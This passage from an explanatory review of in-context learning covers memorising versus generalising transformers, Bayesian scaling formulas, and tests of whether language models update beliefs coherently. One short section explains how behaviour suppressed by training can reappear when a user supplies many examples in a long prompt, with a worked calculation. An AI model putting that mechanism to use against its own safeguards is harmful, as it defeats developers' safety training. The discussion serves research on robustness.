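- **Classification.** The prompt lists noisy versions of several items, each with a label of 0 or 1. It ends with another noisy version of one of those items, and the model supplies the missing label.

In classification, the memorising predictor compares the last item with every item in the training set and ignores the rest of the prompt. The generalising predictor compares the last item with the earlier items in the prompt and averages their labels, giving closer matches more weight, so it can label items that never appeared in training.

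The account treats training as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. A hypothesis gains probability by predicting the training data well, but complex hypotheses start with less of it. Write N for the number of training steps and D for the number of tasks. The logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

η(N, D) = γ N^(1 − α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

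ΔL(D) is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M, so it measures the advantage of memorising. It's almost always positive. The factor γN^(1 − α) measures how much evidence the network has absorbed. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every example fully, but a neural network's loss falls more slowly as training continues, so the researchers let evidence grow more slowly than N.

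The last term is the complexity penalty:

ΔK(D)^β = log 2 × [K_M(D)^β − K_G(D)^β]

K_M and K_G should be the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the two predictors. No procedure can compute those lengths in general, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with standard software and used the size of the smallest file. K_M grows with D because the memorising predictor stores every task. The exponent β sets how heavily the network penalises the extra length.

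The odds give a probability for M, p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the formula predicts that the transformer's output will be p times M's answer plus (1 − p) times G's. Early in training there is little evidence, so the penalty dominates and G gets most of the weight. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the penalty and the weight moves to M, which is how the account explains transient generalisation.

The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. The researchers fitted them to the outputs of 11 training runs at a time, using 80% of the combinations of training length and task count and holding back the rest. They did this for 72 sets of runs with different settings, network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression. It agreed with 92% of their classifications, and its predictions for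 urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with theirs. The researchers also measured each transformer's relative distance, which is 0 when its outputs match G and 1 when they match M. The formula's probability for M correlated with this measure at 0.98 or higher in every setting. Dropping any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

This is unusually strong support for an optimality explanation, but the formula considers only two predictors and does not apply to the first part of training. The researchers compared it with transformer outputs on the training tasks, not on new ones. In three classification conditions, the compressed files also gave the wrong complexity penalty, so the researchers multiplied the estimate for G by five. The penalty was possibly wrong because file sizes leave out how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

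### Why wider networks memorise more

The researchers also varied the width of the feedforward layers from 32 to 512 units. These layers are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Wider networks memorised at task counts where narrower ones still generalised. The formula reflects this through β, which fell exponentially with width.

A small change in β can have a large effect. Suppose M compresses to 10,000 bits and G to 2,000. The penalty is about 38 with β = 0.5 and about 13 with β = 0.4, so the loss term exceeds the penalty with about a third as much evidence at the lower value.

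Setting η to zero gives the time to transience, the number of training steps at which M overtakes G:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1 − α))

The next table uses invented numbers, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, to show how width and task diversity have opposite effects.

| Case | Loss advantage of memorising | Complexity penalty | Steps until memorising takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network, few tasks | 0.10 | 10 | 10,000 |
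| Wide network, few tasks | 0.10 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Narrow network, many tasks | 0.05 | 20 | 160,000 |
| Wide network, many tasks | 0.05 | 10 | 40,000 |

If the developer stops training after 5,000 steps in each case, the narrow network with few tasks still generalises, while the wide one has begun to memorise. The wide network has lower loss on the training tasks but does worse on new ones. Relaxing the capacity limit has therefore brought it closer to the ideal set by the training objective, which is not the ideal that someone interested in new tasks would choose.

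More tasks delay the change in two ways. They increase the penalty, because M has more to store, and they usually reduce the loss advantage, because a denser sample of tasks makes M's predictions more like G's. As the loss advantage approaches zero, N* goes to infinity, so the network would generalise however long the developer trained it. In the nine-urn example this would hardly matter, since M and G already give nearly the same answers. It matters more when tasks have many dimensions, because even a long list of tasks covers the family sparsely. Raventós and colleagues found that as they increased the number of coefficients, the memorising predictor became less like ridge regression, while the transformer stayed close to it.

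The formula predicts that the time to transience grows faster than the number of tasks, and in the urn setting it did. The researchers trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million with 256 and 10 million with 512. With 256 and 512 urns, however, the transformers moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicts. The researchers also used a schedule that gradually reduces the size of each training step. With a constant step size, some transformers levelled off before they had fully memorised.

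A network that generalises at first and memorises later had enough capacity to memorise all along, so this result is not evidence that the narrower networks could not memorise. A bias towards simple solutions, combined with too little training, kept such a network near G. Its shortfall from the training optimum was therefore due to imperfect training and not to a resource constraint.

The fit has not been tested as a forecast of larger networks either. β differs between widths, so matching the outputs of a 256-unit network isn't enough to predict β at 4,096 units. One could extrapolate the exponential decline in β, but that trend comes from networks with very few units.

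### Whether generalisation can last

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes this. In its linear-regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during training, but approached the memorising predictor faster. Raventós and colleagues based their conclusion only on the distance to ridge regression, which can't show this difference in speed. The later study infers that transformers would probably end up memorising at every task count it examined, though perhaps only after a very long time.

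The measurement is an improvement, but the refutation is weaker than it looks. Even the smaller transformer of Raventós and colleagues had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, and with about 1,000 or fewer, they too saw it approach ridge regression and then move away from it. Runs with 256 and 512 tasks may therefore be below the threshold. The two studies used different amounts of noise and training, so their thresholds may differ. Still, these runs provide little evidence about transformers trained on tens of thousands of tasks.

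The two studies also disagree about what "Bayesian" means. Raventós and colleagues call a model Bayesian if its prior covers only the training tasks, so a model that generalises beyond those tasks does not qualify. The later study argues that the generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the wider family of tasks, and that learning it can be optimal for a learner whose prior favours simple solutions. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. A prior chosen after seeing the behaviour is no more predictive than an objective chosen that way. The three-parameter formula partly avoids this problem because it predicts when the weight will move from one predictor to the other.

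Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, provide evidence that each side may be right about a different range of task counts. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The generalising solution counts how often each state has followed the current one in the prompt. The memorising solution identifies which training chain produced the prompt and uses that chain's memorised probabilities.

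With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers went from using simple state frequencies to memorising, without ever learning to generalise from pairs of states. With more than 94, they first learned to generalise from pairs, and in the middle range they later memorised. The gap between learning to generalise and memorising grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − number of chains)², so going from 3,500 to 6,300 chains would make that gap about 25 times as long. Gibson and colleagues expect that with more than about 7,000 chains, the transformer would generalise indefinitely.

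The two thresholds have different causes. At the threshold of around 94 chains, the outcome depends on which solution forms first. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing raised the threshold tenfold.

The 7,000-chain threshold seems to be a true capacity limit. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network containing only the parts needed for memorising. One part summarises the prompt as a vector that identifies the chain, and another decodes that vector into predictions. The number of chains at which memorising stopped giving an advantage grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector, up to about 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the decoder cut that number of chains by a factor of ten.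 If a small network could memorise up to 1,000 chains and a deeper one up to 10,000, then after long enough training on 5,000 chains, the small network would still generalise and the deeper one would memorise.

A developer who adds capacity can also add tasks, which might keep a larger network generalising rather than memorising. Gibson and colleagues also found that the memorising circuit itself learned to generalise when its vector was long enough and there were enough training chains. So more capacity doesn't always hinder generalisation, but it does raise the number of tasks the developer needs.

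The main uncertainty is whether generalisation lasts above 7,000 chains. The researchers could not establish from any run that a network will never memorise, so they extrapolated from how the delay grew. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that the transformers memorised, put the limit nearer 5,000. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* has no such limit in its formula, which implies that a network will eventually memorise if doing so has any loss advantage. Whether it does depends on whether it can store the tasks.

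### Language models and Bayes' theorem

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of the tasks it contains, so nobody can compute the memorising or the generalising predictor for a language model trained on it. Researchers can still test a model for coherence by checking whether it revises its probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. A model can pass such a test and still be wrong about the world, because the test compares its probabilities only with one another.

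Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their items concerns a person whose favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." In separate prompts, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each author before the evidence, to each author after it, and to the evidence when the prompt had already named the author. This gives two quantities:

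expected update = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [odds of Austen after the evidence / odds of Austen before it]

Bayes' theorem requires the two to be equal. The coefficient is their correlation across 6,460 combinations of alternatives, evidence and preceding conversation, in ten categories. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, generated most of this material.

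Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, all trained only on next-token prediction and none larger than about 14 billion parameters. The coefficient rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It was also higher in models that scored better on four of six standard benchmarks. It rose with longer training too, but the increase was not statistically significant.

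A model that always moved exactly half as far as Bayes' theorem requires would still have a coefficient of 1, so a high coefficient does not show that the updates are the right size. The slope of observed on expected updates measures their size. Ideally it is also 1, but it was far lower in every model. It was 0.381 for a Llama 3 model with 1.24 billion parameters and 0.457 for one with 8.03 billion. If both authors start out equally likely and the evidence is four times as probable for Austen, the ideal probability for Austen is 80%. A slope of 0.381 gives 63%, and 0.457 gives 65%.

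The larger Llama model has about 6.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one, or 0.81 factors of ten, and its slope is 0.076 higher, which is a gain of about 0.094 for each factor of ten. Its slope is still 0.543 below 1. If the trend continued in a straight line, closing that gap would take another 5.8 factors of ten, or a model with about five quadrillion parameters. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the other families show that a line through two points is unreliable.

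| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Further factors of ten to reach a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 to 14.77 | 0.667 to 0.743 | 0.390 to 0.482 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.658 to 0.739 | 0.381 to 0.457 | 5.8 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 to 10.31 | 0.594 to 0.688 | 0.295 to 0.352 | 9.0 |
| Pythia | 0.21 to 12.00 | 0.505 to 0.681 | 0.340 to 0.396 | 19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.477 to 0.595 | 0.351 to 0.329 | never |

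Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates are too small. The slope was lower for evidence that the models found less probable, and the researchers suspect that their evidence sentences are much less likely than the names. Noise may also contribute. If the model's probability for a sentence depends partly on wording unrelated to the author, the expected updates contain random error, which flattens the slope even when a model updates correctly.

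This measure's ideal may also differ from perfect text prediction. The author's name comes before the evidence in the prompts for the expected update and after it in the prompts for the observed update. This order is irrelevant to a reasoner who treats the two sentences as facts about a person, but a next-token predictor treats them as two different texts, and people may write one more often than the other. A perfect predictor of human text could therefore have a slope other than 1. If so, models that got ever better at predicting text would not necessarily converge on the measure's ideal.

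An earlier study suggests otherwise. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed judging models by their logical consistency on questions whose answers nobody can verify. They found, for example, a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which a sports record went up and down over time. According to Imran and colleagues, the study found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5, although it did better on other checks.

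One explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model that learned "A is B" in training often fails to infer "B is A". Imran and colleagues doubt this explanation because the reversal curse should also have hurt the larger models in their own test. They suggest that the results differ because the studies used different measures. Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. Suppose a small model should change its log odds by 0.5 but changes them by 0.25, while a larger model should change them by 2 but changes them by 1.5. The larger model makes 75% of the required update and the small one makes 50%, yet the larger model's error is twice as big.

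That explanation is plausible, but the studies also tested different kinds of model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are chat models, which OpenAI trained further after next-token prediction. Imran and colleagues recommend repeating their test on larger models and on models with this further training. Applying both measures to the same models, before and after further training, would help separate the two explanations.

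## More context and the approach to Bayesian inference

A model's predictions may improve as a longer prompt gives it more examples. This forecast is easy to confuse with another, that the predictions may approach those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which reads the same prompt and improves too. Suppose the ideal predictor's error falls from 0.20 with 25 examples to 0.10 with 100, while a model's error falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Both errors have fallen by 0.10, so the gap between them is still 0.05, and the model's error has gone from 25% above the ideal's to 50% above.

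### How examples select a task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* gives the best-known theoretical argument that models approach the ideal. It assumes that every training document follows a hidden concept. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process with an unseen state that changes at every token and determines which tokens are likely. A prompt lists independent examples of one concept, such as several people's names with their nationalities, and ends with a name whose nationality the model must supply.

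An ideal predictor of such documents doesn't know the concept, so it averages over the possibilities:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

More examples shift the weight in this average toward the right concept. If θ* is the concept behind the prompt and θ is a wrong one, then after n examples the odds of θ against θ* are the prior odds multiplied by exp(n·r). Here r is the average, over the examples, of the logarithm of the ratio of an example's probability under θ to its probability under θ*. If r settles at a negative value, each further example shrinks the odds by a roughly constant factor, and the wrong concept soon has almost no influence on the answer.

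The joins between examples complicate this. Biographies don't run from one person's nationality to another person's name, so every concept makes such a prompt improbable, and a wrong concept might happen to make it less improbable than the right one does. The theorem therefore requires the prompt's concept to be distinguishable, which means that for every wrong concept

KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

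The left side adds up, over the k tokens of an example, how far the wrong concept's predictions are from the true ones. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. Suppose each example provides 0.5 units of evidence against a wrong concept, and the starts and separators provide at most 0.2 per example in its favour. The odds of the wrong concept then fall by a factor of at least e^0.3 per example on average, to about 5% of their starting value after ten examples. If the starts and separators could provide 0.6, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they add terms only to the left side.

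Under this condition, the answer to which the ideal predictor assigns the highest probability becomes the best possible answer as n grows without limit. The theorem covers only that top answer and its error rate, so the predicted probabilities could still differ from the true ones. It also assumes that the model fits the distribution of training documents exactly, which removes the limits on capacity and training before the prompt grows. The theorem therefore describes the memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training concepts. A real model behaves this way only if it stays close to that predictor on long, oddly joined prompts, which are rare in training text.

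In the accompanying experiments, average loss was a poor guide to how well networks learned from prompts. The researchers trained small networks on documents from five concepts. On prompts with 64 examples, a 16-layer transformer chose the right answer 85% of the time. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, was right 96% of the time, although its loss on ordinary documents was slightly worse (1.35 against 1.33). A four-layer transformer failed to learn from examples of concepts missing from its training data, as one would expect of a predictor that memorises.

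### Splitting the error in two

To tell improvement from approach, one needs to know how much of a model's error the ideal predictor shares. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a standard identity for squared error:

expected error = excess risk + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal reasoner has read the examples. It is the same for every model, and only more examples reduce it. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's answer and the ideal reasoner's. Suppose the prompt leaves 4 and 6 equally likely as the true value. The ideal answer is 5, with an expected squared error of 1. A model that answers 5.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, so its excess risk is 0.25, the square of its distance from 5. With squared-error loss, as a model's excess risk goes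 to zero, its answers as well as its expected loss converge on the ideal reasoner's, at least on average over prompts.

Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the excess risk of a simplified transformer. Write N for the number of training prompts, p for the number of examples in each, m for the number of features the network computes, and d for the number of values that describe an example. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the excess risk is at most

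m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the ideal answer changes with the examples. More features reduce the first term but increase the second, which only more training data can bring back down. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink in proportion to (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). If α is 1 and an example consists of one input and one output, four times as much training data halves them. With nine inputs, halving them takes 64 times as much.

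According to this bound, a developer can make the excess risk as small as desired, but only under demanding assumptions. The simplified transformer gives every example equal weight, so it can't respond to the order of the examples. The inputs and task functions are bounded, and the ideal answer changes only slightly when one example changes slightly. The bound also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training error, which real training doesn't guarantee. The test tasks come from the training distribution, and the test prompts are no longer than those in training.

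Wakayama and Suzuki also trained an ordinary transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks. Its excess risk fell as the number and length of the training prompts increased. A formula with both quantities explained 91% of the variation, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. This supports the general form of the bound but not its exact exponents.

They also prove that, for a mixture of task types and under certain conditions, the ideal predictor's uncertainty about which type it faces shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. A short prompt therefore mostly tests whether a model can recognise the type of task, while a long one tests how well it learns the details. A model could do well on short prompts and still learn the details inefficiently.

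### How many extra examples a transformer needs

*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) found this pattern in Fourier regression. Each task was a random wave, a sum of sines and cosines with random coefficients and a highest frequency between 1 and 10. The prompt contained noisy points on the wave, and the transformer predicted the wave's height at a new position. It had to infer the number of frequencies and their coefficients. Every training prompt used a new wave, so the memorising and generalising predictors were the same.

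The Bayes-optimal predictor for these tasks is Bayesian model averaging. It fits a separate ridge regression for each of the ten possible highest frequencies, then averages the ten predictions, weighting each by the probability of its highest frequency given the examples. Joo and Klabjan trained a 12-layer transformer for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength. The training prompts had up to 50 examples and the test prompts up to 100.

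They then ranked the error levels the transformer reached from worst to best and used these as targets. For each target, they divided the number of examples the transformer needed by the number the ideal predictor needed. This ratio was at most about 1.1 for the easiest 30% of targets, around 1.2 at the 70th percentile and 1.45 at the 99th. At the 99th percentile, a transformer with 100 examples does as well as an ideal predictor with about 69. If the ideal predictor's error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, the transformer's error with 100 examples is about 20% higher than the ideal predictor's with the same number.

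The transformer's error kept falling as prompts grew, but its answers stopped getting closer to the ideal's after a few examples. A plot of error alone would not show this. Joo and Klabjan saw the same pattern in a crude method that averages the ten regressions with equal weights and never learns which highest frequency is right. Standard statistical methods that pick a single highest frequency did worse than the transformer with few examples but better with many. For the hardest fifth of targets, the transformer failed in about 20% of cases even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods needed.

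The inefficiency appeared even in prompts with fewer than 50 examples, the most the transformer had seen in training, so the length of the test prompts does not fully explain it. In most settings, the error curve showed no break at 50. The excess risk rose sharply only when prompts were more than twice as long as those in training.

Joo and Klabjan also trained transformers with two and three times the layers, attention heads and width, and others on prompts of 100 and 200 examples. Both changes lowered the excess risk, but it still remained roughly level over a range of prompt lengths instead of falling towards zero. They report this for only one of the nine combinations of noise and signal.

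### The order of limits

To see the effect of a constant excess risk, suppose the ideal predictor's error after t examples, known as the Bayes risk, is 1/√t, and a model's error is 1/√t plus that excess risk.

| Target error | Examples needed by the ideal | With an excess risk of 0.05 | With an excess risk of 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 45 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 131 |
| 0.06 | 278 | 10,000 | 444 |
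| 0.05 | 400 | never | 712 |

If the target is 0.1, an excess risk of 0.05 leaves only 0.05 for the Bayes risk, so reaching the target takes 400 examples instead of the 100 needed with no excess risk. Cutting the excess risk to 0.0125 leaves 0.0875 and reduces the number to 131. The saving grows from small to enormous as the target gets harder.

The outcome depends on which limit is relaxed first. If the model stays the same and the prompt grows, the error levels off at 0.05 while the ideal's goes to zero. If the prompt stays the same and better models bring the excess risk to zero, the model matches the ideal at that prompt length. If both change together, the result depends on how fast each changes. To keep a model's error within 10% of the ideal's, the excess risk must be at most 0.1/√t, which is 0.01 with 100 examples and 0.001 with 10,000. If the excess risk falls as one over the square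 root of the amount of training data, a prompt 100 times as long requires 100 times as much training data.

Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their theorem shows that the number of extra examples must grow as the target gets stricter, unless the excess risk is negligible or further examples remain almost as informative. But it assumes, rather than proves, that the excess risk never falls below a fixed level beyond some prompt length. Any learner with such a floor, whether it learns from its prompt or by changing its weights, will fall behind an ideal whose error goes to zero.

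The experiments are better evidence of a floor, but only for particular transformers. Enlarging the model or lengthening its training prompts lowered the floor in Joo and Klabjan's experiments, and Wakayama and Suzuki's bound implies that it can be lowered indefinitely for prompts within the training length. Imperfect training may also have contributed. Joo and Klabjan's standard procedure ends after a million steps without reducing the step size, which can keep a network from settling at its best weights.

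They reply, in effect, that lowering the floor takes too much training data or computation, because loss falls only as a power of either. This reply is stronger when the exponent is smaller. To cut the excess risk from 0.05 to 0.0125, a developer needs 16 times as much data if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as much if it is 0.1. The evidence favours the forecast that better-trained models will approach the ideal at any given prompt length within their training range, but not the forecast that a given model will approach it as its user adds examples.

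### Evidence in any order

Nobody can compute the excess risk for ordinary language models, because nobody knows the ideal predictor's prior. A different test uses evidence whose order carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeable, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. A Bayesian reasoner who treats the patients as independent draws from one population multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each result, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that any predictor whose predictions don't depend on order at every length behaves like Bayesian inference under some prior. A tester can therefore reorder the evidence and check whether the model's predictions change, without knowing the prior.

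Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this called the martingale property. A predictor that has seen some data and then invents further data should not change its prediction on average, because invented data contain no new information. The generalising predictor for the urns has this property. After 6 reds in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of 7/12. If it invents the next ball, it gets red with probability 7/12 and moves to 8/13, or gets another colour with probability 5/12 and moves to 7/13. On average it ends up where it started:

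(7/12) × (8/13) + (5/12) × (7/13) = 7/12

Falck and colleagues describe a company that, halfway through a drug trial, asks a language model to invent data for the remaining patients and uses it to decide whether to stop early. If the property fails, the model's estimate of the drug's effect may shift even though nobody has treated another patient. They call this an introspective hallucination. They tested models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on three artificial tasks. The property mostly held for short runs of invented data, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian reasoner's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

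This result rules out exact Bayesian inference under any prior that treats the data as exchangeable, but not an ideal predictor of human text, whose predictions would depend on order because order matters to people. Writers often put their best example first, for instance. Order can matter even in the artificial documents of *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. In that paper's experiments, a transformer's accuracy varied by 10–40% across all 24 possible orders of the same four examples. Some of that variation could reflect correct inference under the training distribution, though probably not most of it.

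### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test and ask how much prediction quality the failure costs. They measure the cost as the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the model's. Averaged over the possible orders of the examples, it splits into two parts:

average cost of one order = cost of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

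Suppose the Bayesian probability of a 1 is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 when the examples are in one order and 0.4 when they are in the other. The averaged prediction is exactly right, so it has no excess loss. Each order alone has an excess loss of about 0.03 bits, which averaging removes entirely. A model can therefore be Bayesian on average without being Bayesian for any particular prompt. The decomposition holds for any model, so whether the averaged prediction is close to the ideal has to be tested experimentally.

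Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models random sequences of 256 symbols and compared their predictions with the Bayesian ones. With two possible symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies of the symbols, especially in short sequences. Observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

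These losses are small in bits, but they are equivalent to discarding most of the examples. After 256 symbols, an ideal predictor that began without knowing the frequency of 1s loses only about 0.003 bits per symbol compared with one that knew it. The smaller Qwen model's total loss is therefore around 0.023 bits per symbol, which the ideal predictor would reach after roughly 30 symbols. The larger model's loss matches the ideal predictor's after roughly 50. The larger model does better, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

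Chlon and colleagues prove a bound that allows the probabilities from two different orders to differ by about 0.17 (root mean square), even when the average penalty is only 0.020 bits.

In a regression task with one input, the smaller Qwen model's gap from the ideal predictor fell from 0.388 bits with 25 examples to 0.131 with 100. This doesn't necessarily contradict Joo and Klabjan, whose transformers stopped approaching the ideal, because the Qwen model came closer in absolute terms but used its examples less and less efficiently. Its gap fell to about a third, while the ideal predictor's own loss from not knowing the coefficients would have fallen to about a quarter, since that loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The prompts were also far shorter than the models' context limit, so the result doesn't show what happens near it.

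### Drift over long interactions

Falck and colleagues used artificial tasks, and drift might be less of a problem in ordinary use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with a few answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. So did further training with a penalty for drifting, and accuracy did not fall.

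Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Their test also compares the model only with itself. A model passes if it always gives the same wrong answer with complete confidence, or if it picks an option at random and then repeats it forever. Stability is therefore evidence of coherence but not of convergence on any particular ideal.

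New evidence is a harder test than repeated answers because the model has to change its beliefs by the right amount. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games with hidden information. In one, a repeated game with two actions, the models had to work out which of two fixed strategies an opponent was using. The others were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that they don't know a secret word.

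Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, rather than relying only on what the models wrote. They treated the probe's output as the model's internal belief and used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient of Imran and colleagues to compare changes in this belief with those that Bayes' theorem requires. For example, if one strategy plays action A 80% of the time and the other plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds of the first strategy, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20.

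At first, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem better than their stated beliefs did. But the coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's updates in the two-action game were about the right size early on and too small later. The prompts were short, so these models lost coherence long before they ran out of context. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the opponent's first and most recent actions were easier to recover from Llama's internal activity than those in between, although the order of actions carries no information when the opponent's strategy never changes.

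If beliefs stop responding to evidence, the step that selects the right concept in the 2021 theorem fails, because it needs every example to keep shifting the odds. However, a probe may be less accurate when a belief is close to certainty, which would lower the coefficient even if the model updated correctly. The standard prompt for the two-action game also says that players may adapt their strategies. A Bayesian reasoner who took this seriously would never become very confident about the opponent, so later updates would look too small if we assumed the opponent's strategy was fixed. The prompt asked for only the letter of an action, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning before answering would affect the updates.

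### Predicting the curve in advance

If models update in a Bayesian way, we should be able to predict how their behaviour changes with prompt length before testing it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora et al., 2024) attempts this. According to Wakayama and Suzuki, it models the error curve as a series of Bayesian updates and predicts when behaviour that developers have suppressed will reappear in prompts with many examples.

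A simplified calculation shows why an unwanted behaviour might reappear after further training. Suppose the training has reduced the behaviour's prior probability to about 1 in 1,000, and each example of it in the prompt doubles its odds. After ten examples, the odds are about even. If developers reduce the prior another thousandfold, to 1 in a million, it takes only ten more examples, or 20 in total, to reach even odds, so a user with a long enough prompt can still bring the behaviour back.

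This forecast is sensitive to the decline in updating that Sobotka and colleagues report. Suppose the first example doubles the odds, but each later update is 10% smaller on a logarithmic scale than the one before. Any number of updates then adds up to fewer than ten doublings, which multiplies the odds by less than 1,024. A behaviour with a prior probability of 1 in a million therefore never exceeds a probability of about 0.1%.

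Researchers can't tell from short prompts which forecast is right. After five examples, the shrinking updates and constant updates of 0.82 doublings each both add up to 4.1 doublings. After 40 examples, the shrinking updates add up to 9.9 doublings and the constant ones to 32.8. Researchers therefore need to test a curve fitted to short prompts on much longer ones to tell whether a model is still learning from its examples or has nearly stopped.

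## More computation at inference

Most of the models in the previous section had to answer immediately. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that must answer in the next token can't work longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. Increasing inference compute, the computation a model does while answering, relaxes this limit without changing the weights or the evidence in the prompt. The ideal therefore stays the same, so varying inference compute tests the forecast more cleanly than varying model size or prompt length.

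*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for convergence. Models that did Bayesian inference badly when they answered immediately were almost exact when they could reason first. Reasoning alone was not enough on problems with no exact formula, but a model that could also run code came very close to the ideal.

### What each kind of computation adds

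Reasoning tokens relax the limit on serial steps. A network with 40 layers can do at most 40 steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can continue the calculation for as long as it has room to write.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary from run to run. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one removes some of that variation. But with more samples, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, which may not be the ideal one. If a model gets a question right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote over three answers lowers its accuracy to 35%, and a vote over eleven lowers it to 25%.

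Search lets a system consider more options, such as continuations of a chess game or drafts of a proof. Its value depends on how well the system can tell which option is best, so search can do harm when the system judges options by a flawed proxy. Code execution removes arithmetic slips and makes it practical to do a million operations. None of the four corrects a misunderstanding of the problem.

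### Bets that always lose

Filbry and colleagues first tested coherence using Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. If they also think there is a 0.5 probability that it won't happen, they will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together always pay one dollar.

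The researchers took questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark and tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, broke the second requirement by giving an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. If each bet paid $1, a bettor could sell the model the $140 bet for 90 cents, buy the $150 bet from it for 80 cents and make at least 10 cents whatever the share price did.

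When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B were given each question in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. Violations became much rarer for all three models when related questions came in the same conversation, falling to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

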